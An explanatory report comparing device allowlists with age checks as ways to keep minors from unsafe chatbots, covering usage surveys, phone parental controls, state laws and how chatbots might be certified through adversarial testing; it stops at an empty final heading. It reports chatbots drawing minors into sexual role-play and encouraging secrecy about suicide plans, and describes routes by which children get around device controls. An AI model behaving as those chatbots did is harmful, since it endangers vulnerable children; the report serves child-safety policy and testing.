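# Device Allowlists and Age Checks as Ways to Keep Minors Away from Unsafe Chatbots

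## The two approaches and the chatbots at issue

A chatbot is a program that answers a user's messages in ordinary language. Most teenagers in Britain and the United States now use one, and some chatbots have drawn minors into sexual role-play or long conversations about suicide. Parents and legislators can try to keep minors away from such chatbots in two broad ways. Device allowlists limit a child's phone or computer to services that somebody has approved. Age checks identify which of a service's users are minors so that the service can refuse or restrict them.

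The approach that sorts services uses an *allowlist*, a list of approved apps, sites or services, and the device blocks anything not on it. A *blocklist* instead names the forbidden services and leaves the rest open. Parents can write an allowlist themselves, but few can test how a chatbot behaves over weeks of conversation, so most proposals of this kind would rely on *certification*, a judgement by a body other than the child's parent that a service meets a child-safety standard.

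Sorting people relies on *age assurance*, which is any method of establishing whether a user is above or below a given age. *Age verification* uses evidence tied to a person's identity, such as a government document. *Age estimation* guesses age from a physical feature, usually a face, while *age inference* deduces it from behaviour, account history or other records. Not every source uses the terms this way. In Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*, an article on age checks for AI, "estimation" includes guesses from what people talk about or shop for, which count as inference under the definitions above.

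In practice, both approaches involve classifying users and services. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* that limiting children's exposure requires classifying users, classifying content and matching the two. With an allowlist, the parent classifies the user by choosing which device gets the list. With an age check, a legislator or the company classifies the service by deciding that it needs a check.

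### A 14-year-old at each gate

Suppose a 14-year-old girl hears about a companion chatbot, which is built to simulate a friend, partner or character in a continuing relationship. Her father has turned on an allowlist on her phone. When she looks up the app and taps it, the phone blocks it because it is not on the list. The chatbot's maker does not learn that she tried, collects no proof of her age and does not have to cooperate.

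If her phone has no allowlist, she can open the same chatbot, and its maker has to work out how old she is. It may ask for an identity document, use software to estimate her age from a selfie, or infer her age from how she uses her account. If the method places her under 18, the service turns her away or switches her to a restricted version. If it takes her for an adult, or if the service asks only for a birth date and she types a false one, she gets full access.

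The two approaches differ most in how they treat chatbots that nobody has classified. If a chatbot launched last week and no parent or certifier has reviewed it, an allowlist keeps minors from using it, because the device blocks everything not on the list. The drawback is that the device would also block a harmless algebra tutor released the same day. Age checks have the opposite default, so a minor can use the new chatbot if the service doesn't run a check.

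A service that checks ages must still decide how to treat someone whose age it cannot tell, and British and American law have differed on this. According to Lueks and colleagues, Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code requires services that children are likely to use either to treat every user as a child or to reliably tell children from adults. Transformer reports that the 1998 US children's privacy law has let companies accept a ticked box as sufficient evidence that a user is 13 or older.

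Chatbots are also harder to classify than pornography sites. More than 20 American states require age checks on sites where a substantial part of the content, typically a third, is pornographic. In *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics argue that such thresholds are meaningless for a chatbot, which writes each reply on demand and has no stock of material to measure. Anyone compiling an allowlist has the same problem and must judge a product from a sample of its possible replies.

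### Two designs that resemble an allowlist

Two other schemes also run on the child's device, and people often confuse them with an allowlist. In the first, adult sites label themselves as adult, and the device blocks anything with that label. This is effectively a blocklist, which can work well with publishers who want to obey the law but doesn't block a chatbot whose maker attaches no label.

The second is the *age signal*, a message from a device or app store telling an app which age bracket its user is in. California's Digital Age Assurance Act (A.B. 1043), signed in October 2025, follows this model. According to Hatheway's *The Promise and Limits of Device-Level Age Attestation*, the user enters an age when activating a device, or a parent does so for anyone under 18, and the device then passes a bracket such as "younger than 13" to apps. Nobody checks the age the parent entered. ITIF's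 *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a Washington technology-policy think tank, proposes a simpler version, an opt-in "child flag" that a parent switches on once. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to look for the flag and obey it. In both versions, the app still decides what to do with the information the device sends.

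| Design | Who classifies what | If the chatbot's maker does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | A parent or certifier approves services | The device refuses the chatbot |
| Blocking of self-labelled adult sites | Each site labels itself | The device opens it |
| Age signal | A parent or user states an age, and the device passes it on | The child gets in |
| Age check by the service | The service classifies its users | The child gets in |

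### Which chatbots, and how many minors use them

Companion chatbots include Nomi, Character.AI and Replika, whose maker advertises it as a friend that users can fall in love with. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer any request. Other chatbots, such as Meta AI and the one in Snapchat, are built into apps that children have for other reasons. An allowlist can easily exclude a companion app like Replika. Excluding built-in chatbots is harder, because approving a messaging app usually means approving the chatbot inside it.

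General-purpose chatbots are hard to classify because a pupil may open ChatGPT for a maths problem and then ask it why a friend has stopped talking to her. The UK government seems to have had this overlap in mind in June 2026, when it announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* notes that the same announcement promised to restrict similar functions on AI chatbots more widely. ITIF, by contrast, complains that many American bills don't distinguish between types of chatbot and so would regulate Siri as if it were a romantic companion.

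Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children and their parents in August and September 2026. Of the children online, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the figure for adults as 64% and reports that 35% of the children who used chatbots did so daily.

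The newest American figures come from a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families and campaigns for child-safety rules. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, and the institute concludes that age gating does not appear to be working. The survey supports that conclusion for the minimum ages now in force, but it is much weaker evidence about document checks or face scans, which few of these children are likely to have encountered.

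A Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers, published in December 2025, found that 59% had used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI and 9% Character.AI, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. Part of the gap between that figure and Pew's 9% for Character.AI must come from the question, since Pew's figure covers a single service and the 72% covers anything that counted as a companion.

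Purposes are harder still to pin down. For schoolwork the surveys broadly agree: 53% of child chatbot users in Ofcom's survey, and 54% of all teenagers in a later report by Pew Research Center (2026), which also found 57% searching for information and 47% looking for fun. For emotional use the answers run from a small minority to a majority:

- Ofcom found that 9% of child users turned to chatbots for company or someone to talk to.
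- Of the children who use any kind of AI, 37% have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, according to a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026).
- Nearly two-thirds of 5,500 American students use chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. This comes from the JED Foundation, a mental-health charity, by way of NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

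The JED question is so broad that a student nervous about a chemistry test would count. Ofcom's question is narrow, and a child who asks a chatbot for advice about a friend may not think of that as company. The 37% is probably the most useful of the three figures, because it describes an act that a child can recognise and report. Whichever figure one prefers, far more minors use ChatGPT than any dedicated companion chatbot, so much of the emotional talk must take place on general-purpose chatbots. A parent who approves ChatGPT for homework has also approved it for emotional talk, and then depends on whatever restrictions OpenAI applies to minors.

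### The share protected

We can compare the two approaches on equal terms using the *share protected*, the fraction of minors for whom every step of a safeguard works. Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives this fraction.

For an allowlist:

**share protected = (a parent sets it up) × (the child uses that device) × (the list and its enforcement hold)**

For an age check:

**share protected = (the service complies) × (it recognises the minor) × (the minor does not evade the check)**

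Each rate applies only to the cases that passed the previous step. For example, the second allowlist rate is the share of children who stick to the listed device, among those whose parents set up a list. It may well be higher than the rate for all children, because parents who set up a list probably watch the family laptop too. If so, multiplying averages for the whole population would give too low a figure.

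In a hypothetical case where 40% of parents set up an allowlist, 75% of their children use only the device it covers, and the list blocks unsafe chatbots for 90% of those children, the share protected is 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.90, or 27%. Making the list perfect would raise that share only to 30%. Getting 60% of parents to set one up would raise it to about 40%, if the other two rates stayed at 75% and 90%.

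Common Sense Media found that among American children who use AI, 78% use it on their own device, 44% on a school computer or tablet, and 26% on a shared family device (children could give more than one answer). An allowlist only on a child's phone would not cover the school devices that 44% use, unless the school has its own allowlist.

The age-check formula needs two counting rules. Compliance has to be weighted by how many minors use each service, since one compliant service with millions of young users matters more than a hundred obscure ones. A minor who meets a check on one chatbot and moves to another without one counts as evading it. The New York University researchers report that something similar happened with pornography after Britain's age-check rules took effect in 2025, when sites that ignored the rules had large increases in British visitors. They fear that children refused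 by mainstream chatbots could likewise end up using foreign services or models running on their own computers, which may have fewer safeguards.

### Who wants what

The strongest calls for age checks come from bereaved parents and child-safety groups. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, asked the US Senate for proper age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Common Sense Media says nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, has circulated a model age-verification bill. The GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley introduced in Congress with support from both parties, would require companion services to verify ages and exclude minors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes all of these measures and wants a general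 privacy law instead. Its analyst Joe Mullin told Transformer that "there's no form of age verification that is not privacy invasive". ITIF rejects both age checks for all users and bans for minors, and prefers its child flag and better parental controls.

Companies have money at stake in each choice. Hatheway reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI backed California's age-signal law. The law suits Meta and OpenAI because devices would collect the ages, while Google would both send the signal through Android and receive it through Gemini. Requiring websites to check ages creates a market for firms that sell age checks, and requiring devices to do it would spare Aylo, which owns Pornhub, the cost of running them. Under an allowlist, chatbot makers would lose every young user whose device did not list their chatbots.

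None of these parties bases its argument on an allowlist of certified chatbots, and none of the laws and bills described here requires one. ITIF counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills in August 2026, in addition to several federal ones, so a bill not described here may require an allowlist. The federal bills that ITIF singles out use other methods: age verification in the GUARD Act, parental settings such as time limits in Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz's CHATBOT Act, and tiers of chatbots in the revised CHAT Act.

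The closest existing arrangement is German and predates chatbots. Lueks and colleagues explain that under Germany's treaty on the protection of minors in the media, a provider of material unsuitable for younger teenagers may meet its duty by attaching an electronic age label that certified filter software can read. A recent reform also requires makers of operating systems and app markets to build in parental controls. Germany certifies the filter, but each provider still labels its own material, and no outside body has to approve a chatbot before a child's device will open it.

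## How a device enforces an allowlist

A child can usually reach a chatbot on a phone by installing its app or opening its website. An allowlist has to cover both and keep working when the child tries to change the settings, so a parent needs several separate controls.

### Setting up the list on an iPhone

The father starts by setting up a child account for his daughter, linked to his own. Apple requires one for children under 13 and offers one up to the age of 18 (Apple, 2026). The account turns on limits on adult websites and age restrictions in the App Store, based on the birth date it lists. According to Apple's *Child Safety*, some safeguards may stay off if that date is wrong. If his daughter opened an account years ago and gave her age as 21, he has to correct the birth date first.

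Next he sets a passcode for Screen Time, which contains the iPhone's parental controls. Anyone with the passcode can loosen the settings, so Apple notifies parents when somebody enters it on the child's device.

iOS 27, released on 14 September 2026, added controls that let a parent setting up a device choose which built-in apps the child gets: a few essentials, a recommended set or the parent's own selection (Mendes, 2026, *Here's what's new with parental control features in iOS 27*). For other apps, an older feature called Ask to Buy sends the parent a message when the child tries to download something, and the parent approves or declines. A request lapses after 24 hours if the parent ignores it (Apple, *Approve what your child can purchase and download with Ask to Buy*). Together, these settings amount to an allowlist of the built-in apps the parent selected and the downloads the parent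 approved.

Children have had at least one way around the list. In June 2026, Gadget Hacks' *How iOS 27 Screen Time Parental Controls Close One Gap, Miss Another* relayed The Verge's finding that a child could reinstall a deleted app from the purchase history without a new request if the child or a family member had downloaded it before. None of the changes Apple had announced by then fixed this. If the father had once tried the companion chatbot on his own phone, his daughter might have been able to install it without asking him.

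Blocking the app does little if the chatbot also has a website. Apple's *Use parental controls on your child's iPhone and iPad* describes the strictest web setting, which opens only approved websites. Few parents would want to type in every site a teenager needs for school. Ask to Browse, a feature in iOS 27, takes less work because it sends the parent a request whenever the child wants to open a new website in Safari. Parents can also approve whole lists of sites in advance, according to 9to5Mac (2026), and the feature extends to content embedded in a page.

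Apple turns Ask to Browse on by default only for children under 13, so the parent of a 14-year-old has to switch it on. Otherwise, the phone still uses a blocklist of known adult websites, but a companion chatbot that nobody has classed as an adult site would get through.

*Parental controls*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains that some home wi-fi routers can apply one set of rules to every device that connects, including laptops, games consoles and smart TVs. A parent can allow a managed list of sites or block particular ones. The router offers less control than software on each device, though, and its rules stop applying when a child's phone switches to mobile data.

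Many internet providers also offer filtering. One method uses the domain name system (DNS), which translates a site's name into a numerical address. The provider refuses to look up sites in forbidden categories. In *Age Verification Architecture*, a draft for internet engineers, Knodel, Scalone and colleagues (2026) describe such filtering as a useful baseline because it needs no identity documents, but insufficient on its own. Two of the four authors work for companies with an interest in this kind of filtering: Vodafone, a network operator, and Qoria, which sells child-safety software.

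### What other tools permit

On Android, parents can use Google's Family Link to approve downloads, block apps and filter websites. They can also limit a child's Chrome browser to approved sites, although Family Link's filtering is weak outside Google's own services, according to PhoneArena.

Microsoft's family tools block websites on Windows and report which apps, sites and games a child has used. The parent and the child each need a Microsoft account. The purest allowlist among Microsoft's products is probably Kids Mode in its Edge browser. According to *You're in control with parental controls*, by New Zealand's media regulator, the Classification Office, Kids Mode opens only sites on an allowlist and requires a password to exit. It is easy to start because it doesn't require a child account, but it protects a child only while it is running.

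Some manufacturers sell phones for children that leave out the web browser and the open app store. The family starts with the manufacturer's short list of apps instead of having to restrict an ordinary smartphone. Apple has a comparable product for children without an iPhone, Apple Watch For Your Kids, which offers calls, messages, maps and music. Devices like these remove most routes to a chatbot, but also much of what a teenager wants a phone for, so they probably suit an 8-year-old better than a 14-year-old.

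| Tool | Apps | Websites | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Screen Time | Parent approves each download | Approved sites only, or a request for each new site in Safari | Parent can restrict Siri and Apple's AI features, and can refuse other chatbots as whole apps or sites |
| Google Family Link | Parent approves downloads and can block apps | Parent can limit Chrome to approved sites | Parent can refuse them as whole apps or sites |
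| Microsoft family tools | Parent sets age and time limits | Parent blocks sites; Edge Kids Mode opens only listed ones | Parent can refuse them as whole sites |
| Home router | Varies by product | Parent allows or blocks sites | Parent can refuse them as whole sites |

Neither regulator's guide mentions a setting that blocks all chatbots at once. Apple's new time limits work by category, and the categories Apple names are entertainment, games and social media. A parent who wants to block all chatbots therefore has to recognise each one when a request for it arrives.

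An allowlist works only if the software enforcing it does. *Apple's Latest Parental Control Update Is Causing Problems For Users* (Hawkins, 2026) reported in October that the iOS 27 controls sometimes blocked apps parents had approved and ignored parents' settings. *Child Safety Features in appleOS 27* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Verge reporter, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, who found that a family couldn't use the new Screen Time until it had updated every compatible Apple device in its group. Devices too old for the update can't use it at all. Tsai also quotes Dan Moren, whose 4-year-old has a hand-me-down 2017 iPad that can't run the new software. Hand-me-downs are common among children, so many of their devices may lack the newest controls.

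### Why filtering a whole device is hard

Even perfect software would face the limits that the security engineer Eric Rescorla describes in Educated Guesswork's *How not to mandate device-based age assurance*. A device runs many programs from many makers, and the operating system has little power over what a program displays unless its maker cooperates. Legislators tend instead to picture a device as one thing that can refuse to show forbidden material.

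Filters can block a list of known bad sites or try to recognise bad material as it appears. Rescorla considers both methods poor. Blocklists block some harmless sites and miss some harmful ones. An allowlist lets through far fewer harmful sites but blocks many more harmless ones.

**Other browsers.** A rule in Safari doesn't restrict other browsers. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) point out in *Age Assurance Online* that anybody can build a browser from the open-source code behind Chrome or Firefox, leave out the restrictions and offer it for download from another country. This weakens VanderSloot's (2025) proposal in *Device-based Age Verification* to require browsers to obey the operating system's content preferences and the labels on websites, because authorities would struggle to find and compel a browser maker abroad.

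App stores offer a better point of control. On an American iPhone, every app comes through Apple's store, and in the European Union, where other stores may operate, Apple must still authorise each app. Android is looser, because users can "sideload" apps from outside Google's store, and some can "root" the phone, replacing its operating system with one that doesn't enforce the restrictions. Rooting takes some technical skill, so Rescorla and colleagues don't expect it to become widespread.

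An allowlist of apps deals with most of this, since the father can decline a request for another browser. It is harder for him to block the browsers inside other apps, such as those Instagram and Facebook use to open links. Apple describes Ask to Browse as a Safari feature, and as of June it hadn't said whether the feature also covered pages that open inside an app such as Snapchat. Apple could make the feature cover other browsers, at least in the United States, where it requires every iPhone browser to use Apple's engine, WebKit.

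A filter in the router, or in a separate program on the device, checks which sites the device connects to. Traditionally, it could read a site's name when the device looked up the address and again in the opening message of the connection. Two newer technologies hide the name: DNS over HTTPS encrypts the lookup, and Encrypted Client Hello encrypts the opening message. Engineers designed them to stop outsiders from watching what people do online, but they also hide site names from a parent's router. A control inside the browser avoids this problem because the browser itself opens the site.

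**Factory resets.** Nearly every consumer device lets its owner erase it and set it up again, which is how people recover a phone that has stopped working. A child who can do this can set the phone up as an adult's, which removes the allowlist. Rescorla proposes requiring a passcode to reset a device in child mode, as Apple's Screen Time already does. He notes that none of the American device mandates he reviewed seems to require this.

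The same remedy is much weaker on a laptop or desktop, where a user can generally install a fresh copy of the operating system. Computer users also routinely install programs themselves. About 70% of desktop users browse with Chrome, and most of them downloaded it. Windows warns people about programs from unidentified developers but lets them run the programs anyway, and Linux, a free operating system, has no central company that could impose restrictions.

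According to Rescorla and colleagues, the operating system on a locked-down computer would have to refuse any program that its maker had not reviewed, which would prevent people from writing and running their own software. A parent might accept this for a 9-year-old but would probably have to unlock the machine for a 15-year-old who is learning to program, and the teenager could then install an unrestricted browser. Families also share computers, and a child who uses a parent's account gets the parent's settings.

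An allowlist should therefore be fairly hard for the 14-year-old to get past on an up-to-date phone with a protected passcode. On the family laptop, she could get past it in an afternoon, or in a minute if her father leaves his account logged in.

### Chatbots inside approved apps

These technical weaknesses also affect allowlists meant to block other kinds of software. Chatbots pose a problem of their own because they can be built into an approved app or website, where a minor can reach them even when the allowlist works as intended.

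Rescorla and colleagues observe that blocking a whole app suits only "all-or-nothing" apps, such as a calculator, which is entirely harmless, or a hookup app, which is entirely for adults. A dedicated companion app fits this pattern well enough, but a search engine, messenger, game or school tool that includes a chatbot doesn't, because the parent wants to block the chatbot and keep the rest.

Google's Gemini has its own app and web address, so a parent can block it. But an allowlist can't separate the AI answers on Google's ordinary results page from the other results, because both come from the same approved site through the same connection. Google's SafeSearch setting doesn't help much either. It hides explicit results such as pornography, but the chatbot conversations that worry parents may contain nothing explicit.

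Parents also approve an app only once, but apps keep changing. An update can add a chatbot to a messaging app that a parent approved two years ago. Ask to Buy covers downloads and purchases, not new features in an existing app. eSafety advises parents to check their settings after software updates, but this helps only if there is a setting that controls the new feature.

Some apps include their own parental controls. Snapchat lets parents manage its chatbot, My AI, through the app's Family Centre, which is open only to parents over 25. Character.AI sends parents a weekly summary of which characters a child talked to and for how long, but this doesn't block anything. A parent has to find each of these controls separately, and the companies can change or remove them.

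A device could also try to judge the conversation itself. Apple already does something similar with pictures. Its Communication Safety feature detects and blurs nudity in Messages and FaceTime, and iOS 27 extends it to gore and violence. Apple offers a similar tool for other companies' apps, but only works if developers choose to build it in. Conversations would be harder to judge than pictures, because a single message about feeling lonely is usually harmless, and the danger in the worst cases built up over weeks. To detect that danger, a device would have to read and remember the child's private conversations, which many families would find worse than a block.

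A simpler answer is for companies to publish separate apps. A parent can approve YouTube Kids, for example, while refusing the main YouTube app. If a messenger came in a version without a chatbot, or a homework tutor in a version that refused personal conversation, an ordinary allowlist could permit that version and block the original. Somebody would still have to judge whether the children's version was safer, since the device can't.

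### Chatbots in the operating system and on the device

Some AI features come with the phone rather than in an app that a parent can refuse. Apple (2026) announced a new assistant, Siri AI, in the same release as its parental controls, alongside AI features in Safari, Messages and Mail. Protect Young Eyes, which advises parents on online safety, raised a related concern about iOS 26, the previous version, in which a user could take a screenshot, select an object in it and ask ChatGPT about it. A child might therefore reach ChatGPT even if a parent had never approved the ChatGPT app.

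Parents can turn much of this off. According to eSafety, Apple's restrictions cover the use of artificial intelligence, including Siri. The menu is hard to find by chance, though. In iPhone Life's *New iPhone & iPad Parental Control*, the path to the restrictions goes through Settings, Family, the child's name and Screen Time.

A language model can also run entirely on the user's own device. Developers publish many models for anyone to download, and a laptop can run the smaller ones without an internet connection. Once the model is downloaded, a router has no traffic to filter, and no company is running a service that could check the user's age. The remaining control is to restrict which programs the device will run.

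An allowlist on a phone can keep a child from running a downloaded model, since her father would have to approve the program that runs it. On an unmanaged laptop, an allowlist is as weak against a downloaded model as against a downloaded browser. Models small enough to run on these devices are less capable than the leading ones, but a child looking for a sympathetic character to talk to may not need the most capable model. For downloaded chatbots, at least, a device control has a clear technical advantage over an age check.

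### Laws that require filters or parental controls

Utah's SB 104 requires every device activated in the state to contain a filter, ask the user's age during activation and turn the filter on automatically if the answer is under 18. The device must also tell the user when the filter has blocked a website. An adult with the password can turn the filter off.

The law is much weaker than that list suggests because of how it defines a filter. Rescorla quotes the definition as "generally accepted and commercially reasonable software" that can block obscene material in browsers and search engines that the manufacturer owns or controls. On an iPhone, the duty covers Safari but not another company's browser. Rescorla thinks manufacturers could probably comply with the filtering they already offer, and that users could get around it by downloading other software.

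SB 104 protects children from chatbots much less than an allowlist would. It targets obscenity, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages a child to keep a suicide plan secret. One of the filter's methods listed in the statute is blocking known obscene websites, which is a blocklist. The statute's definition doesn't cover companion apps, even if their conversations are sexual, because they are neither browsers nor search engines.

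A South Carolina bill, H.4689, tried to close the gap for other companies' software. It would have required a filter able to block obscene material reached through any browser or search engine, whoever made it. Rescorla thinks nobody knows how to build such a filter if the requirement is taken literally. The state has not enacted the bill.

Lueks and colleagues describe a new German requirement that operating systems and app markets include parental controls. It covers apps as well as websites, so it suits chatbots better than Utah's filter does. The controls could include an allowlist, as Apple's already do, but the requirement is only to provide them, so parents still decide what to block.

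Utah's other device law, SB 142, is one of the age rules for app stores. It is closer to an allowlist in that it involves a parent's consent for a minor's account.

Under SB 104, the filter is on unless an adult turns it off, and an allowlist law could do the same. If every child's phone came with the list already on, the share of children protected would depend on how many parents left it on, which is likely to be far more than would set one up. But the list would have to be good enough that parents didn't turn it off, which would be hard to achieve if it blocked half of what a teenager needs for school.

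A default allowlist would also give a few companies a lot of power. Knodel and colleagues object to age verification by operating systems because the companies that make them could end up controlling access to apps for reasons other than age. This objection applies at least as strongly to a default allowlist. Apple and Google control the operating systems on most phones, and they have their own chatbots, Siri AI and Gemini. Competing chatbots would need a place on their lists.

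## How a chatbot would be certified as safe for children

App stores, privacy programmes, non-profit raters and independent auditors could all certify chatbots for an allowlist, but they check different things, and some cannot remove a child's access to a chatbot.

| Certifier | Who tests | Standard | Who pays | Who can remove a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | The developer fills in a questionnaire and Apple reviews the app | Sensitive content and features, with extra rules for children's apps | The developer, through fees and commission | Apple |
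| US privacy "safe harbor" programmes | The programme's staff | Rules on children's data | Member companies | The programme can expel a member, but the app stays available |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Its researchers | Eight principles and a set of severe harms | Donors and technology companies | Nobody |
| Audits under the proposed SAFE KIDS Act | An independent auditor | Standards set by the Federal Trade Commission | The chatbot's provider | A court, at the commission's request |

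### App stores

App stores have a head start because phones can already enforce their ratings. A parent can set an iPhone to block apps rated above a chosen age. According to Apple's *Design safe and age-appropriate experiences for your apps and games*, a developer declares what sensitive content an app contains, how often it appears and whether the app has features such as messaging. Apple uses the answers to assign a minimum age of 4, 9, 13, 16 or 18. Google's store uses a similar questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition, a group of national and regional ratings bodies.

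Self-reported ratings work for a game, whose maker knows how much violence is in it. The maker of a companion chatbot can't know how often the chatbot will produce sexual replies without running thousands of conversations, and the maker gains younger customers by guessing low, as critics say happened with Character.AI's app. Apple also earns commission on many of the apps it rates.

Apple's Kids category is stricter. A person must review the advertisements in its apps, and apps may not pass identifying information to third parties without a parent's consent. Purchases and outside links must be behind a "parental gate", such as a sum that a small child can't do. But the category's age bands stop at 11, so it doesn't cover a 14-year-old who wants a companion chatbot, and none of these rules deals with how software should respond to a child who is thinking about suicide.

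### Privacy programmes

The 1998 US children's privacy law covers the data of children under 13. It lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, approve programmes run by industry groups as "safe harbors". A company that joins a programme and follows its rules counts as complying with the law. The programme reviews its members every year and can discipline or expel them.

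A similar programme for chatbots would combine private testing with public supervision. But the existing rules cover only data, so a companion app could obtain parental consent, store every message securely and still encourage a child to hide self-harm.

Supervision has also been patchy. In 2014 TRUSTe, which ran one of the programmes and also sold other privacy seals, settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual checks on seal holders. In 2021 another operator, Aristotle, left the list of approved programmes after FTC staff raised concerns about how well it monitored its members.

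### Non-profit raters

The Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that tests AI products, comes closest to examining what parents worry about. Its researchers pose as curious, vulnerable and provocative teenagers, where possible on accounts registered to minors with the product's protections switched on. The institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* lists five "Red Line" harms: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, delusional beliefs and disordered eating. The institute currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures.

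The overall rating has five levels, from Minimal to Unacceptable. The institute doesn't average its scores, because good homework help could then offset failures that endanger a child's life. A severe harm gets a High rating even if testers consider it unlikely, and an Unacceptable rating if it is any more likely than that.

The Youth AI Safety Institute rates products whether or not their makers cooperate, but it can't remove them. If an operating system used its ratings as an allowlist, it would matter more who funds the institute. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, and in January 2026 its parent organisation, Common Sense Media (2026), and OpenAI jointly backed a California ballot measure on child safety. The institute has since given ChatGPT its worst rating, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have bought any leniency. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute*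 lists a Moderate rating for Claude, which Anthropic makes, and that rating may be entirely deserved. But a certifier that decided which chatbots children could open would need income that didn't come from the chatbots' makers.

### The audit in the SAFE KIDS Act

In June 2026, U.S. Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, unveiled the SAFE KIDS Act, which would require every chatbot provider to undergo an independent audit each year. The auditor would use test accounts instead of real children's conversations, and would check the chatbot's replies, parental settings, data handling and crisis protocols. The FTC would set the auditors' professional standards and testing methods.

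The payment rules look unworkable as drafted. The provider bears the cost, but the auditor must have received no money from any chatbot provider in the previous three years and must promise to take none during the audit. Read literally, the rules would bar a firm that a provider paid for one audit from carrying out another for three years. The FTC could avoid this by collecting fees and paying the auditors itself, but the bill does not provide for that.

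Under the bill, a poor audit result would not by itself remove a chatbot from phones. The FTC would receive the full report in confidence, and the public would get summaries. The agency could seek fines of $1,000 per user for each missing safeguard, or $10,000 for certain wilful violations, and could ask a court for an injunction. An allowlist needs a public pass-or-fail verdict, which the bill doesn't require.

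OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) proposes a lighter arrangement, in which providers test their own products before release, monitor them afterwards and publish their child-safety policies. It does not include an independent audit, and this omission would spare OpenAI the expense and the risk of a public failure.

### Why a chatbot is harder to certify than a film

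A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, whereas a film examiner can watch exactly what children will later see. A certifier can therefore infer fairly little about a chatbot's next answer from one good answer about self-harm, which is why the institute often repeats its prompts.

Chatbots also change after they are tested. AI models often gain new capabilities weekly or monthly, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. OpenAI meant the update to make ChatGPT safer for teenagers, but the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that some protections got worse. A certificate based on the first tests would have been out of date within weeks.

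Under the SAFE KIDS Act, providers would have to reassess a chatbot's risks before releasing a materially different version, but an independent auditor would still review it only once a year.

Long conversations are also hard to test. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) simulated children aged 7 to 11 whose innocent follow-up questions gradually pushed a chatbot towards unsuitable answers. The quality of its answers fell by as much as 0.96 points on a five-point scale. Companion chatbots may take weeks to do harm, which a ten-minute test would miss. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), users described emotional dependence and unwanted drift into romantic or sexual roles, and some felt guilt or grief although they knew the companion was artificial.

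On services such as Character.AI, users write characters that other people talk to. A certifier could test the 100 most popular characters, but a user could publish a dangerous new one the same day. The certifier would probably have to refuse to certify the service unless its maker limited children to characters that had passed.

### How many tests would be enough

Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of its conversations. If a certifier runs *n* independent tests, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, the certifier sets that chance at 5%:

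(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so ***p* ≈ 3/*n***. After *n* tests with no failures, the certifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
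| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations. A chatbot that handled a million conversations a day could pass that test and still fail 100 times a day. The true number might be much lower, even zero, but the test couldn't show that.

By contrast, a certifier would need only about 60 tests without a failure to confirm that a chatbot meets the institute's 95% threshold for crisis disclosures. So few tests are enough because the threshold is loose. A chatbot that only just met it would miss 50 of every 1,000 children who clearly disclosed a crisis.

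The 30,000 figure is also a best case. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the certifier would need about 47,000 conversations for the same assurance. The tests would have to resemble children's real conversations, and 30 rewordings of one scenario would not count as 30 independent tests. If the certifier used an AI judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe conversations, people would have to read about 300 false alarms from 30,000 conversations. Much of this work would have to be repeated whenever the company updated the model.

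Still, software can simulate the teenagers, which makes 30,000 conversations feasible.

### What recent tests found

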